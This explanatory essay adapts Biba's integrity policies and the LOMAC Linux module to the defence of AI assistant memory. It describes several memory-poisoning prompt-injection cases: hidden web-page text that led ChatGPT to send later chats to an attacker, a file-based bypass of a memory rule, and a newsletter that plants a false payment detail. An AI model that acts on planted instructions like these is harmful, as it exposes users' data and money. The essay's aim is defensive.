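# Biba and low-water-mark integrity models as templates for protecting AI assistant memory

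## Assistant memory, planted instructions and the idea of integrity

An integrity model is a set of rules for which programs may change which data on a computer. The best-known family of these models comes from *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report that Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted many users to share one machine without corrupting each other's work. Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's trust level to that of the least trusted data it has read. The program then may not change anything with a higher trust level.

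The same worry now applies to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They read web pages and email written by strangers, and they keep notes about their users between conversations. A stranger who gets a sentence into those notes can steer later conversations without seeing them. One proposed defence closely follows Biba's idea. Once an assistant has read a web page or an outside email, the software around it blocks writes to lasting memory for the rest of that conversation. Whether this is a good idea depends partly on how assistant memory works, which is simpler than it looks.

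### How an assistant remembers

A language model keeps nothing between conversations. It produces each output from its context, which is all the text it is given at that moment. A new session (one conversation or task run, with a single growing context) starts without the old text. The harness is the ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores its files. It creates the appearance of memory by saving notes during one session and putting them into the context of a later one.

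Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes how the model can keep files between sessions. The developer gives the model commands to view, create, delete and rename files in a directory, and to replace or insert text in them. The model has no direct access to the files. It requests an operation, such as creating a file with certain contents, and the developer's application carries it out on its own storage and returns the result as text. Anthropic's interface automatically adds an instruction telling the model to look at its memory directory before doing anything else on a task. So if the model saved a file of guidelines for answering customers in Monday's session, it will open that file in Thursday's session, find a line about using first names, and write its reply accordingly.

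Consumer products hide more of this. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes saved in response to strong cues, such as a user's request to remember something, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Since April 2025 a background process has also created memories from past chats without being asked, and in 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the feature around that process. OpenAI's current help article, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources memory can use. Claude's app saves topics during a chat, whether or not the user asks it to, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. All of these are persistent stores, which an assistant writes and a later session may read.

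### Planted instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in content a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. This works because the developer's rules, the user's question and the body of an email all reach the model as one stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as part of a command. Programmers prevented that by setting the command's structure before inserting the input. This solution relies on a formal grammar that separates commands from data, which English doesn't have.

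Developers train models to resist planted instructions, with partial success. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, in a coding environment, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. Newer models may well do better, but the paper also quotes OpenAI's view that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anyone who designs a memory system should probably assume that some attempts will succeed.

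Without memory, an attacker's influence on the assistant usually ends with the session, although effects such as sent emails remain. With memory, injected text can make the model save a note, which the harness will load into later contexts beside the genuine ones. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, interviewed in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), points out that the assistant may act on such a note weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. By then, the newsletter or web page that planted the note is no longer in the context. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) found planted notes that still took effect after 100 harmless sessions.

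The best-documented early case involves ChatGPT. In May 2024, shortly after its memory feature launched, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in it. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the fuller demonstration that Rehberger submitted in June. When a user had ChatGPT look at an untrusted page, hidden text on the page made it save a note. From then on, in every new chat, the app sent the user's messages and its own replies to a server that the attacker controlled. OpenAI released a fix in September 2024 that closed only the channel through which the data left. A web page could still get ChatGPT to store arbitrary memories.

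Ordinary businesses have since taken up the technique. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or promote its products. These were attempts, and Microsoft notes that their effect varied by assistant and over time. The prompts were in links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button placed the text in the user's own message box, where it looked like something the user had typed, so a defence that treats only web pages and email as untrusted could miss it.

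### A newsletter and a dinner preference

The rest of the argument uses one example. A user asks her assistant to summarise a newsletter she received by email. The sender has hidden in it a request to save a false payment detail, which would send her money to the wrong place. The assistant produces the summary. A minute later, in the same session, she mentions that she is vegetarian and asks the assistant to remember it.

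If the injection works and nothing else intervenes, the harness holds two new notes. Weeks later, she asks the assistant in a new session to book a dinner and pay a bill. The harness loads both notes, so the assistant books a restaurant with a decent meatless menu and sends the payment to the attacker.

Memory is meant for notes like the vegetarian one, and OpenAI uses the same preference as an example of what ChatGPT should carry from one chat to the next. But the two write requests look alike to the harness, because the same model issued both through the same tool, in a session that runs with the user's authority. The newsletter is also still in the context when the model writes the vegetarian note, so a hidden instruction could alter that note or add a line to it.

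Screening notes by subject helps only a little here. Anthropic says Claude's app never saves financial account numbers, even at the user's request, so the simplest version of the attack, planting a false account number, should fail there. But an attacker could instead plant a false payee name or payment page address, and screening by subject doesn't check who wrote the text. The safeguards Anthropic recommends to developers who run the memory tool themselves leave the same gap. They cover sensitive data, file size, expiry and attempts to reach files outside the memory directory, and a note taken from a stranger's email would pass all of them.

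### Integrity, confidentiality and the reference monitor

Confidentiality concerns who may see something, while integrity concerns who may change or steer it. When Biba wrote, military computer security had dealt almost entirely with confidentiality. MITRE argues for a separate integrity policy with the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read the database, so it can't be very secret. But military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to alter it, and a single security label can't express both requirements.

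The false payment note violates only integrity, because the attacker changes what the user's assistant will do without learning anything about her. OpenAI's 2024 repair restored confidentiality but did not improve integrity.

For Biba, a system has integrity if one can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is any good. In his MITRE report, he assumes that somebody has checked the program at the outset and then considers how to stop others from subverting it. Nobody has verified a language model in the sense Biba had in mind, which is a reason to rely as little as possible on the model's own judgement.

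A *subject* is something that reads and writes, such as a running program or an assistant session. An *object* is what it reads or writes, such as a file, a web page or a memory entry. Each has an *integrity level*, a rank for how far to trust it not to corrupt other things. In Biba's military setting, the level of a piece of data reflected how much its sabotage could damage national security. A program's level depended on how far the authorities trusted its user and on the least privilege it needed to do its job. The newsletter story needs only two levels, high for the user's own words and her saved memories, and low for anything a stranger wrote.

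The 1977 MITRE report counts running code as a form of reading it, since a subject gets its instructions by observing the object that contains them. The point is minor for conventional software, because most of what a program reads is data that it will never execute. It matters more for a language model, which may take instructions from any text it reads.

Levels do nothing until some mechanism enforces them. Security engineers call that mechanism a *reference monitor*, after a design that Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, put forward for the same Air Force division that later sponsored Biba's work. The monitor stands between subjects and objects and rules on each access. If domain(s) is the set of objects that the policy opens to a subject s, the monitor lets s reach an object o only when o belongs to domain(s). It has to meet three requirements:

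1. It checks every access, with no way around it.
2. Nobody without authority can tamper with it, on purpose or by accident.
3. People can verify that it enforces the stated policy, which in practice means keeping it small.

A language model cannot fill this role for its own memory. The text it is supposed to judge can manipulate its judgment, which breaks the second requirement, and the model is far too large and opaque to meet the third. The harness is a much better place for the check. If the model can only request a write and ordinary code carries it out, a few lines in that code can block the write.

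The first requirement is the hard one in practice, as a later ChatGPT case illustrates. By September 2025 OpenAI had a rule similar to the proposed defence, which barred a chat from using memory if it had used Connectors, the links to services such as Gmail. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researcher Zvika Babo got past it. The idea behind the rule was sound, but the rule did not cover files that the user shared with ChatGPT, and instructions in such a file could still cause ChatGPT to save lasting entries to memory. Babo reported this on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Background processes that write memories from old chats raise a similar difficulty, since a check on the model's write requests will not catch a memory written without such a request.

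### Direct and indirect threats

Biba classified attacks on integrity by how they reach their target. In a direct threat, the attacker writes into the protected data. In an indirect threat, the attacker supplies bad data or a bad program, and a trusted party does the damage by using it. MITRE illustrates the difference with a person's physical safety, where a knife attack is a direct threat and poisoned food is an indirect one. In computing, a Trojan horse is an indirect threat. It is a subroutine that one program gets another to run, and it then misuses its host's privileges.

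(Biba set aside a further kind of trouble, the program that is faulty or malicious in itself, as a job for program verification. An assistant that misremembers its user's diet with no attacker involved belongs there, and integrity levels will not help with it.)

The newsletter's sender has no access to the user's memory store and doesn't need any, because the assistant can write to it. Das and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can plant text in an email but cannot read or write the memory directly. They call the weakness a "confused deputy", meaning a program that holds someone's authority and uses it on a third party's behalf. The newsletter is also an example of what researchers call "indirect prompt injection", in which the planted text arrives in content the assistant reads rather than in the user's own message.

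Guarding against direct threats is comparatively easy, because a monitor only has to compare the subject with the object it is trying to change. MITRE observes that guarding against indirect threats requires the system to know, at each access, where the information originally came from and what path it took. In the newsletter's case, the information passes from the sender's email into the session, then into a memory entry, and then into a later session that pays a bill. If the harness checks only the first session's standing permissions and the memory entry, the write will look like an authorised assistant saving a note for its user. To refuse the write, the harness must track what the session has already read.

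## Biba's policies: refuse the read, lower the reader, or forbid only the write

Biba worked out three policies for dealing with an indirect threat. The system can refuse to let a trusted program read untrusted data. It can allow the read and then take away some of the program's rights to write. Or it can allow the read, leave those rights alone, and rely on the program to handle bad input sensibly. All three policies include *no write up*, the rule that a subject may not change an object above its own level, which is enough to stop direct threats.

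### The elements of the model

In his MITRE report, Biba builds every policy from the same few parts. There is a set of subjects, a set of objects, a set of integrity levels, and a function level(x) that gives the level of any subject or object x. The expression level(a) ≤ level(b) means that a ranks no higher than b. Subjects have three kinds of access:

- To *observe* an object is to read it in a way that can affect what the subject does next.
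- To *modify* an object is to change it so that a later reader could tell the difference.
- To *invoke* another subject is to ask it for a service, such as running a procedure.

Biba treats invocation as modification because the request changes the state of the subject that receives it. By his definition, an assistant session observes a newsletter as soon as the text enters its context. This holds even if the model follows no instructions in the newsletter, since any text in the context can alter the output.

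Biba made each level out of a class and a set of compartments, so levels need not form a single ranking. The classes are named confidential, secret and top secret, as in the secrecy system, but they measure the harm from sabotage. The compartments are areas of work, such as logistics or budget control. One level is at or below another if its class is no higher and the other level includes all its compartments.

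When levels include compartments, some pairs of levels have no order. Young's University of Texas lecture *Modeling Integrity* includes a subject with compartments A and B and an object of the same class with compartments B and C. Neither set contains the other, so under strict integrity the subject may neither read nor write the object. The minimum of two such levels is the highest level at or below both, which here has the same class and only compartment B.

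This structure is still in use. CheriBSD's *mac biba.4*, a manual page for a research version of the FreeBSD operating system, documents a Biba module with grades from 0 to 65,535 and up to 256 compartments. The module also has a label that counts as equal to every other label, so anything carrying it is exempt from the rules.

All these policies are mandatory, so users and their programs cannot relax them for an object while it exists. Biba also studied access lists that users can edit, but he could prove very little about them. In Multics, the time-sharing system that the Air Force wanted to secure, anyone who could modify a directory could grant access to everything beneath it. A memory store in which the model could edit its own trust labels would have much the same weakness.

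### The rules

The three policies share two rules:

- **Write:** s may modify o only if level(o) ≤ level(s).
- **Invoke:** s₁ may invoke s₂ only if level(s₂) ≤ level(s₁).

Each policy then has its own rule for reading:

- **Strict integrity:** s may observe o only if level(s) ≤ level(o).
- **Low-water-mark:** s may observe any o, and immediately afterwards level(s) becomes min(level(s), level(o)).
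- **Ring:** s may observe any o, and level(s) never changes.

Under strict integrity, a subject may not read anything less trusted than itself or write to anything more trusted. These rules reverse those of the Bell-LaPadula model for military secrecy, which forbids a subject to read above its clearance or write below it.

Biba adapted the low-water mark from ADEPT-50, a 1960s time-sharing system that tied a subject's rights to the most secret object it had read. In his version, a subject's level can fall but never rise. The write and invoke rules use the current level, so a subject's rights depend on its history.

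The ring policy is named after the protection rings in the Multics hardware. It stops a subject from writing to objects of higher integrity but doesn't restrict what it reads. Biba left each program to check its own input, and he noted that someone would have to verify the program to be sure it did.

Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity* point out that the policies rest on different assumptions about how far to trust a subject. Strict integrity and low-water-mark both assume that bad input may corrupt a subject, while the ring policy assumes that a subject can take in bad input and still produce good output. That is a lot to assume of a language model, given the prompt injection success rates that Narisetty and colleagues cite.

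The invocation rule prevents a subject from getting a more trusted one to do what it may not do itself, but it also blocks procedure calls that return a result between subjects at different levels. Such a call takes two invocations, one in each direction, and the rule forbids a subject from invoking one at a higher level. A high-level program may therefore start a low-level one, but the low-level program cannot invoke it in turn to report back.

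### One session under each policy

In a three-level version of the newsletter story, the developer's standing instructions are at level 3. The user's own words, her saved memories and the program that pays her bills are at level 2. Anything a stranger wrote is at level 1, along with a scratch file for temporary notes. The session starts at level 2 and attempts these steps in order.

| Step | Strict integrity | Low-water-mark | Ring |
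|---|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's instructions (3) | Yes | Yes, stays at 2 | Yes |
| Change the developer's instructions (3) | No | No | No |
| Read the newsletter (1) | No | Yes, falls to 1 | Yes, stays at 2 |
| Save the false payment note to memory (2) | Does not arise | No | Yes |
| Save the vegetarian note to memory (2) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ask the payment program (2) to pay a bill | Yes | No | Yes |
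| Write a summary to the scratch file (1) | Yes, but there is nothing to summarise | Yes | Yes |

Strict integrity protects the memory store completely, but the assistant can't summarise the newsletter, which was all the user had asked for at that point. Under the ring policy, the assistant gives her the summary and saves both notes. Assistants behave roughly this way when the harness checks only the session's standing permissions.

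Under low-water-mark, she gets the summary and the false note never reaches her memory, but the harness also refuses the vegetarian note and the bill payment. The session's level records only that the newsletter could have influenced a write, not whether it did. The harness therefore has to refuse every write to level 2 after the session reads the newsletter, including the ones the user wanted.

### Why low-level data cannot climb

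Checking one access at a time leaves open whether a stranger's text could reach a protected object by a roundabout route, through several programs and files. Biba called such a route an *information transfer path*. It is a sequence of objects o₁, …, oₙ₊₁ and a sequence of subjects s₁, …, sₙ in which each subject sᵢ reads oᵢ and writes oᵢ₊₁. He then proved the following about the low-water-mark policy:

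**Theorem.** If an information transfer path leads from o₁ to oₙ₊₁, then level(oₙ₊₁) ≤ level(o₁).

The proof only needs a close look at one link of the path.

1. The subject sᵢ reads oᵢ. The read rule sets the subject's level to the minimum of its old level and level(oᵢ), so afterwards level(sᵢ) ≤ level(oᵢ).
2. The subject may go on to read other things, but this can only lower its level further.
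3. The subject writes oᵢ₊₁. The write rule allows this only if level(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ level(sᵢ).
4. Together these give level(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ level(sᵢ) ≤ level(oᵢ).

The same holds for every link, so object levels never rise along the path, and the last object ranks no higher than the first. Biba's own proof for low-water-mark uses an equivalent argument that keeps a running minimum of the levels along the path. He also proved the theorem for strict integrity, where the read rule directly requires level(sᵢ) ≤ level(oᵢ). The theorem does not hold for the ring policy, since the newsletter in the table, at level 1, reaches the saved memories at level 2 in a single link.

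The theorem is most useful when an attack takes several steps. Suppose the lowered session copies the false payment detail into the scratch file, which the policy allows. The next day, a new session starts at level 2 and reads the scratch file. This lowers it to level 1 too, so it cannot save the detail to memory. A harness that recorded only whether the current session had opened an email would not block this attack, because the second session never opened one. The harness must also track the scratch file's level.

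The result depends on several conditions, and whether an assistant's harness can meet them is a question about its design:

- **The reference monitor checks every access.** The proof does not cover a read or write that escapes the monitor, such as a memory saved by a background process.
- **Accesses happen one at a time.** Biba assumes that each access is indivisible, that a second access to the same object waits for the first to finish, and that each subject on the path reads before it writes. If a harness fetched a web page and ran a write request in parallel, it might check the write against the session's old level.
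- **The levels are right.** If a stranger's text enters the system at level 2, the monitor will apply every rule correctly and the attack will still succeed. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found would have this effect.
- **The subject does not spoil data by itself.** A program can't leak a secret that it has never read, but it can corrupt a file without reading anything at all. Purdue University draws the moral that integrity always requires some trust in subjects, and that someone has to justify it.

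Karger, Austel and Toll (2000), in the IBM research report *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity*, complain that Biba never suggested how to decide which programs deserve a high level, and they blame this for the difficulty of using his model. The military could judge a person's trustworthiness by an existing security clearance, but programs had no equivalent. Assigning levels is easier for an assistant's harness, at least for the lowest level. The harness can track which tool fetched a piece of text, so it can give everything from the web or an outside email the lowest level without judging the contents.

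### Marking data instead of refusing writes

Biba also considered two variants in which the system never refuses a write and only keeps a record of what may have gone wrong.

In the *low-water mark for objects*, reading lowers the subject as before, and writing also lowers the object. After s writes o, level(o) becomes min(level(s), level(o)). In the newsletter example, the lowered session could save its note, but doing so would lower the memory store to level 1.

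No rule in this variant ever raises a level. Biba expected careless programs to lower levels until every subject and object had the lowest level of anything accessed. The same could easily happen with assistant memory. The next session loads the store, falls to level 1 before the user types anything, and lowers whatever it writes. Labeling each note separately would slow the decline, but not if the harness loads all the notes into one context. Biba also objected that the variant makes improper changes apparent but doesn't prevent them. He concluded that it was ill-suited to computer systems.

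Purdue University distinguishes between levels that represent the quality of an object's information, which can change with every write, and levels that represent the object's importance to whoever relies on it, which does not change. The low-water mark for objects treats levels as a measure of quality. It still technically prevents flows from low-level to high-level objects, because an object that receives low-level data stops being high-level. But the user's later sessions will rely on her saved payment details just as much after their label drops. The other policies can hold an object to the standard its importance requires.

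The *audit policy* leaves everyone's permissions alone. The system gives each subject and object a second value, its current corruption level, and lowers it after each access:

- After s reads o, corruption(s) becomes min(corruption(s), corruption(o)).
- After s writes o, corruption(o) becomes min(corruption(s), corruption(o)).

An object's value is then the lowest level of any information that could have gone into it. This is a worst case, and Biba noted that a detailed trace of which data a program actually used to make a change could refine it. Nothing stops working under this policy, because the system does not act on the values. Biba objected that the policy therefore cannot prevent damage, since an audit gives notice only afterward. He thought it might suit a community of systems that share information in a generally friendly setting.

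An audit record could show the user which notes in an assistant's memory came from sessions in which the assistant had read a stranger's text, so that she could delete them. But she would have to check the record before the assistant acted on those notes, for example when paying a bill.

### Biba's recommendation and short-lived subjects

Biba recommended strict integrity because he thought it gave the greatest practicable protection, especially against Trojan horses. He also valued its simplicity, since a simple rule that applies everywhere is the easiest to certify. He had in mind theoretical results by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, summarised by Karger and colleagues, which show that no procedure can decide in every case whether a set of permissions is safe when access controls are fully general.

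Biba granted that some organisations would find strict integrity too cumbersome, and suggested they use the ring policy, with programmers responsible for their own defences against indirect threats. If even that was too restrictive, an organisation could fold integrity into its secrecy labels, or use the audit policy if its users were well-behaved. His suggestions do not include the ordinary low-water-mark policy. Later readers have mostly followed him, and Young observes that people now usually use "the Biba model" to mean strict integrity.

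Biba accepted that low-water-mark gives protection similar to that of strict integrity, but rejected it for practical reasons. A programmer can't know in advance what a program will be allowed to write, because each read may shrink the set. A program can also lock itself out of objects it still needs, with "no recovery short of reinitializing the subject", a problem later called self-revocation. Strict integrity avoids self-revocation because a program that attempts a forbidden read is refused but keeps all its rights.

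The effect of lowering a subject depends on what the subject contains. In Biba's application to Multics, a process was a collection of subsystems working for one user, and the mandatory policy treated them all as a single subject. Under low-water-mark, one careless read by any subsystem would have lowered the integrity level of them all. To recover, the user would have had to end the process and set up the whole working environment again.

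An assistant session can be much smaller. The user in the newsletter story can open a new chat and retype that she is vegetarian in a few seconds. At least one design of the period built in frequent fresh starts. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, a 1990 conference paper by Nash and Poland, describes a proposal by William Shockley of Gemini Computers in which each subject lasts for a single transaction. Shockley's aim was instead to catch conflicts of duty that could arise after a subject was created. The trusted part of his system must make extra checks before each transaction, but no subject lasts long enough to lose much when it ends.

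The objection about recovery is therefore considerably weaker for short sessions, but it still applies, because a fresh start helps only if the write doesn't depend on the untrusted read. Suppose the user wants the assistant to remember the date of a concert announced in the newsletter. Any session that learns the date by reading the newsletter falls to level 1 before it can save the date. In a sense the policy is working correctly, since the date is a stranger's claim. But the sender is probably the best authority on the date of its own concert, and the user would reasonably expect to be able to save it. Instead, she would have to type it into a new session herself.

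The new session must also start without any context from the old conversation. If the harness carries over a summary, a level-1 subject wrote it, and by the theorem reading it lowers the new session too. Losing the context of a two-minute chat is trivial, but an agent that is several hours into a task may have built up a great deal of context, and restarting it could be as disruptive as restarting a Multics process.

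Biba's complaint about programming still applies, because a session's rights can change partway through. Short sessions leave fewer steps that can fail after the change. A designer can also put trusted writes before untrusted reads. If the user had mentioned her diet before asking for the summary, the session would have saved the note at level 2 and then read the newsletter.

Strict integrity suits assistants less well than Biba's military programs because much of an assistant's job is to read what strangers wrote. Biba admitted that his preferred policy would make many objects inaccessible. For an assistant at level 2, these would include the whole web and most of the inbox.

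A later group at Stony Brook University disagreed with Biba more directly. Its project page about research from 2014, *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, calls low-water-mark "strictly more usable" than strict integrity, while acknowledging the problem of self-revocation. The argument for this is sound. Strict integrity allows a read only when level(s) ≤ level(o). In that case min(level(s), level(o)) is level(s), so the same read under low-water-mark causes no demotion. Low-water-mark therefore permits every run of a program that strict integrity permits from beginning to end, along with many others.

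The comparison is less clear when strict integrity refuses a read that the program can manage without. The program then keeps its right to write, whereas low-water-mark would have allowed the read and removed that right, as the vegetarian note in the table shows. Strict integrity is therefore better for a program that tries to read low-level data it doesn't need, and low-water-mark is better for one whose job is to read such data. A short assistant session that summarises email belongs in the second group, so most of Biba's case against low-water-mark does not apply to it.

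### Clark and Wilson's objection

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that levels could not express what businesses mean by integrity. Companies had long controlled fraud and error by other means. One is the *well-formed transaction*, an approved procedure that leaves the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, the procedure must make both entries or neither. Another is *separation of duties*. If different people request goods, order them, receive them and authorise the payment, none of them can easily commit fraud alone.

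Neither control depends on rank, so Clark and Wilson built their model on triples, each of which names a user, a procedure and the data items that the user may change through that procedure. In their model, a certified procedure also either converts untrusted input into a valid, trusted item or rejects it. Biba's strict and low-water-mark policies have no such step. Nash and Poland quote Clark and Wilson's conclusion that "a lattice model is not sufficient", where a lattice is an ordered set of levels like Biba's.

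The argument drew 38 security specialists to a workshop that October. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains the papers, including a reply by Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems. Lee thought Biba's model could enforce Clark and Wilson's policy if it used compartments and allowed *partially trusted subjects*. Such a subject has two labels, one for the least trusted data it may read and a higher one for the most trusted data it may write. If the two labels are equal, the subject follows ordinary strict integrity.

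In a bank using Lee's scheme, one compartment could represent the teller role and another the cash accounts. No person holds the cash-account compartment, so nobody can edit an account directly. Once the bank has certified its deposit program, an administrator gives the program a read label for tellers and a write label for cash accounts. The program can then turn what a teller types into an account entry, but it cannot change other kinds of protected record. To separate duties, the bank never gives one person two conflicting roles.

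Shockley proposed a similar scheme at the workshop. He estimated that labels could cover much of what Clark and Wilson required and left the rules about particular users to other mechanisms. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, who wrote the summary in Katzke and Ruthberg, thought the two approaches were broadly compatible. In their view, levels could protect the operating system while Clark and Wilson's rules protected the application running on it.

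Nash and Poland found a case that Lee's labels can't handle. A company enters each invoice, verifies it and then authorises payment. Purchasing officers normally verify invoices, but they also help to enter them when there is a backlog. Nobody may verify an invoice that he or she entered. With fixed labels, the company must either ban officers from entering invoices or let them do both steps on the same invoice. Nash and Poland instead store on each invoice the identity of the person who performed each step, and check it before the next step. They had used this approach and found that it was simple and added little overhead. But a record of individual actions is a different mechanism from an integrity level, so Clark and Wilson were right on this point.

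Lee's partially trusted subjects answer the complaint that nothing can ever move up, but only if somebody certifies them. According to Shockley, such a program must compute its results correctly, and must also tell low-level input from high-level input and act accordingly. Karger and colleagues would have an independent laboratory evaluate the program and decide the range of levels across which it may clean up data. The operating system would read this range from a digitally signed certificate. They also separate reading from execution, so a program with permission to read low-level data still may not run low-level code.

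A language model would be a poor candidate for such a certificate because it may treat anything it reads as an instruction. A small piece of ordinary code would be better, such as a function in the harness that accepts a calendar date and rejects everything else. A developer could check that function thoroughly enough to let it copy the concert date from a level-1 session into memory. The function might still pass a wrong date, but it would not pass a hidden instruction.

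The objection matters less for the memory rule than for a bank. The rule depends only on whether a stranger's text could have shaped a note, and integrity levels can express that, though not whether the user asked for the note or approved its wording. To enforce those conditions too, a harness would need a record of what the user did, much like the one Nash and Poland keep on each invoice.

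## LOMAC: demotion on a working Linux system

Biba did not recommend ordinary low-water-mark, largely because a program could lose rights while it ran. Two decades later, Timothy Fraser of NAI Labs, the research division of the security company Network Associates, chose it for LOMAC, a free security module for Linux. He released a prototype in June 1999 and warned in *LOMAC v0.1* (1999) that it still periodically crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls other programs' access to files, devices and the network. When he announced version 1.0 in January 2001, in *LOMAC v1.0 released* (2001), he considered it stable enough for everyday use and was running it himself.

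When Fraser wrote *LOMAC* (2001), researchers had been building mandatory controls for Unix systems for about 25 years, but mainstream systems had not adopted them. He thought the likely reason was that the controls broke existing software, made extra work for administrators or disrupted people's habits. He wanted a module that would run on a standard Linux kernel with existing programs, need no site-specific configuration, and go largely unnoticed.

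Fraser (2000) wrote in *LWM*, a message to a mailing list for FreeBSD security developers, that he had put compatibility ahead of quality of protection. He thought Type Enforcement, in which an administrator writes rules for which kinds of program may use which kinds of file, was better at limiting each program to the privileges it needs. He liked low-water-mark because the kernel could work out the levels by itself, so users would never have to pick a role or a level from a list.

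### Two levels

LOMAC has two integrity levels, high and low. The high level contains the system's own programs, libraries and configuration files, along with the processes (running programs) that start the system and keep it going. The low level contains programs that use the network and ordinary users' processes, files and downloads. A file's level never changes, while a process can fall from high to low but never rise.

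A low process may not write to, shorten or delete a high file. It also may not send signals to a high process, since a signal can stop a program. These restrictions amount to "no write up". LOMAC enforces the rest of the policy by demoting a high process when it reads a low file. Running a program counts as reading it, as it did for Biba.

Fraser notes that LOMAC cannot determine whether a program that has read low-level data still works properly or has been compromised, so it demotes the program in either case.

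A new process starts at the level of the process that created it. When someone logs in at the machine itself, the login programs run at the high level, so the shell they start, which takes the user's commands, also starts high. But an ordinary user's shell reads its settings from her home directory, which is low, so LOMAC demotes it before she types anything. Every program she then runs from it also starts low. The administrator's home directory is high, so the administrator's shell stays high until it reads something low, and LOMAC doesn't need a list of users to treat the two shells differently.

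LOMAC doesn't need a list of dangerous programs, because it treats every network interface as a low-integrity file. A web server may start at the high level, but LOMAC demotes it when it first reads from the network, which is also the first moment a stranger could take it over.

The arrangement matters most for programs running as root, the Unix administrator's account. An attacker who took over such a program would normally control the whole machine. LOMAC ignores user identity, and an operation proceeds only if both LOMAC and Linux's ordinary permissions allow it. A compromised web server running as root is therefore still a low process and cannot replace a system program. If the administrator runs a downloaded program containing a virus, the new process drops to low when it reads the program file, so the virus cannot copy itself into the high part of the system.

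### Three steps around each system call

A program asks the kernel for a service through a *system call*, such as "open this file" or "write these bytes". Linux kept a table with the address of the function that handled each call. When LOMAC loads, it replaces the addresses of the security-relevant calls with the addresses of its own functions, called wrappers. An administrator could therefore add it to a kernel straight off the installation CD, without changing or recompiling anything. Each wrapper works in three steps:

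1. **Decide.** LOMAC compares the level of the process with the levels of whatever the call would affect. If the rules forbid the operation, the wrapper returns an ordinary error code and stops.
2. **Run the call.** The wrapper calls the kernel's original function, which does the work.
3. **Update the levels.** If the call succeeded, LOMAC records what has changed. It labels newly opened files in memory and demotes a process that has read something low.

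The process doesn't regain control until the wrapper finishes, so it is already low by the time it can act on what it read.

LOMAC checks integrity levels at each write, not only when a process opens a file. Suppose a high-integrity process opens a configuration file, reads from the network, and then tries to write to the file. The network read has lowered the process's level, so LOMAC blocks the write even though the file is still open. This prevents a process from keeping its old rights through a file it opened earlier, but it can also cut off a harmless program in the middle of its work.

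Early versions had a serious flaw in how the first two steps fitted together, known as a time-of-check to time-of-use error. To open a file, a process puts the file's path in its own memory and gives the kernel the address. The wrapper copied the path from there and based its decision on that copy, but the kernel's original function then copied the path from the process's memory again. A process could therefore request a file in its user's home directory, wait for LOMAC to approve, and substitute the path of a system file before the kernel made the second copy.

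In Fraser's fix, the wrapper copies the path into kernel memory once, at the start, and passes that copy to the original function, so the process can no longer change the path that the kernel will use. The original function normally rejects a path that is already in kernel memory, so the wrapper has to turn that check off during the call and do equivalent safety checks itself.

The repair dealt with paths, but security checks in wrappers remained fragile. Robert Watson's *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (2013) describes similar races between wrappers and kernels as easy to exploit. Fraser knew the checks could instead go deeper in the kernel, next to the code that handles the file, but that would have meant changing the kernel's source, which he had ruled out to preserve compatibility.

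### Levels from file paths

Linux had nowhere standard to store an integrity level with each file, so LOMAC works out the level from the file's path. Fraser illustrates the method with three rules, which LOMAC searches from the longest path to the shortest:

| Path in the rule | What the rule covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| /home/httpd | The directory and everything in it | High |
| /home | Only what is in the directory | Low |
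| / | Everything | High |

The first matching rule decides the level. A web page in /home/httpd/html matches the first rule and is high. Fraser's own directory, /home/tfraser, matches the second and is low. The /home directory itself is high because the second rule covers only its contents, so the search moves on to the third. NAI Labs' *LOMAC*, the project's web page, gives a site's web pages as an example of important data that belongs at the high level. Since the web server runs at the low level, an attacker who takes it over can't deface them.

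The real list in 2001 had 25 rules. Because the rules were fixed when the module was compiled, the levels survived a restart and stayed consistent even if someone changed files while LOMAC wasn't running. The method also worked on network drives, which might not be able to store labels.

The weakness of assigning levels by path is that a Unix file can have several names, known as hard links. If one name is in a high directory and another in a low one, the file's level depends on which name a process uses. LOMAC stops anyone from creating such a pair while it is running, but an administrator has to make sure none existed before it started.

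Because LOMAC assigns levels by path, a file's level depends on where it is kept, not on who wrote it. A letter that a user types herself becomes low when she saves it in her home directory. This is reasonable under LOMAC's rules, since any low process she runs could alter the letter later.

### Trusted programs

Some necessary programs do what the low-water-mark model forbids, so LOMAC keeps a short list of *trusted programs* that it never demotes. Fraser describes four of them, each trusted for a different reason.

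The first is `pump`, the program that sets up a computer's network connection. When a computer joins a network, a DHCP server sends it settings, such as which servers to ask for the addresses of websites, and `pump` writes these into a system configuration file. Fraser designed LOMAC to stop remote parties from getting local programs to change such files, which, as he admits, "essentially describes the purpose of pump".

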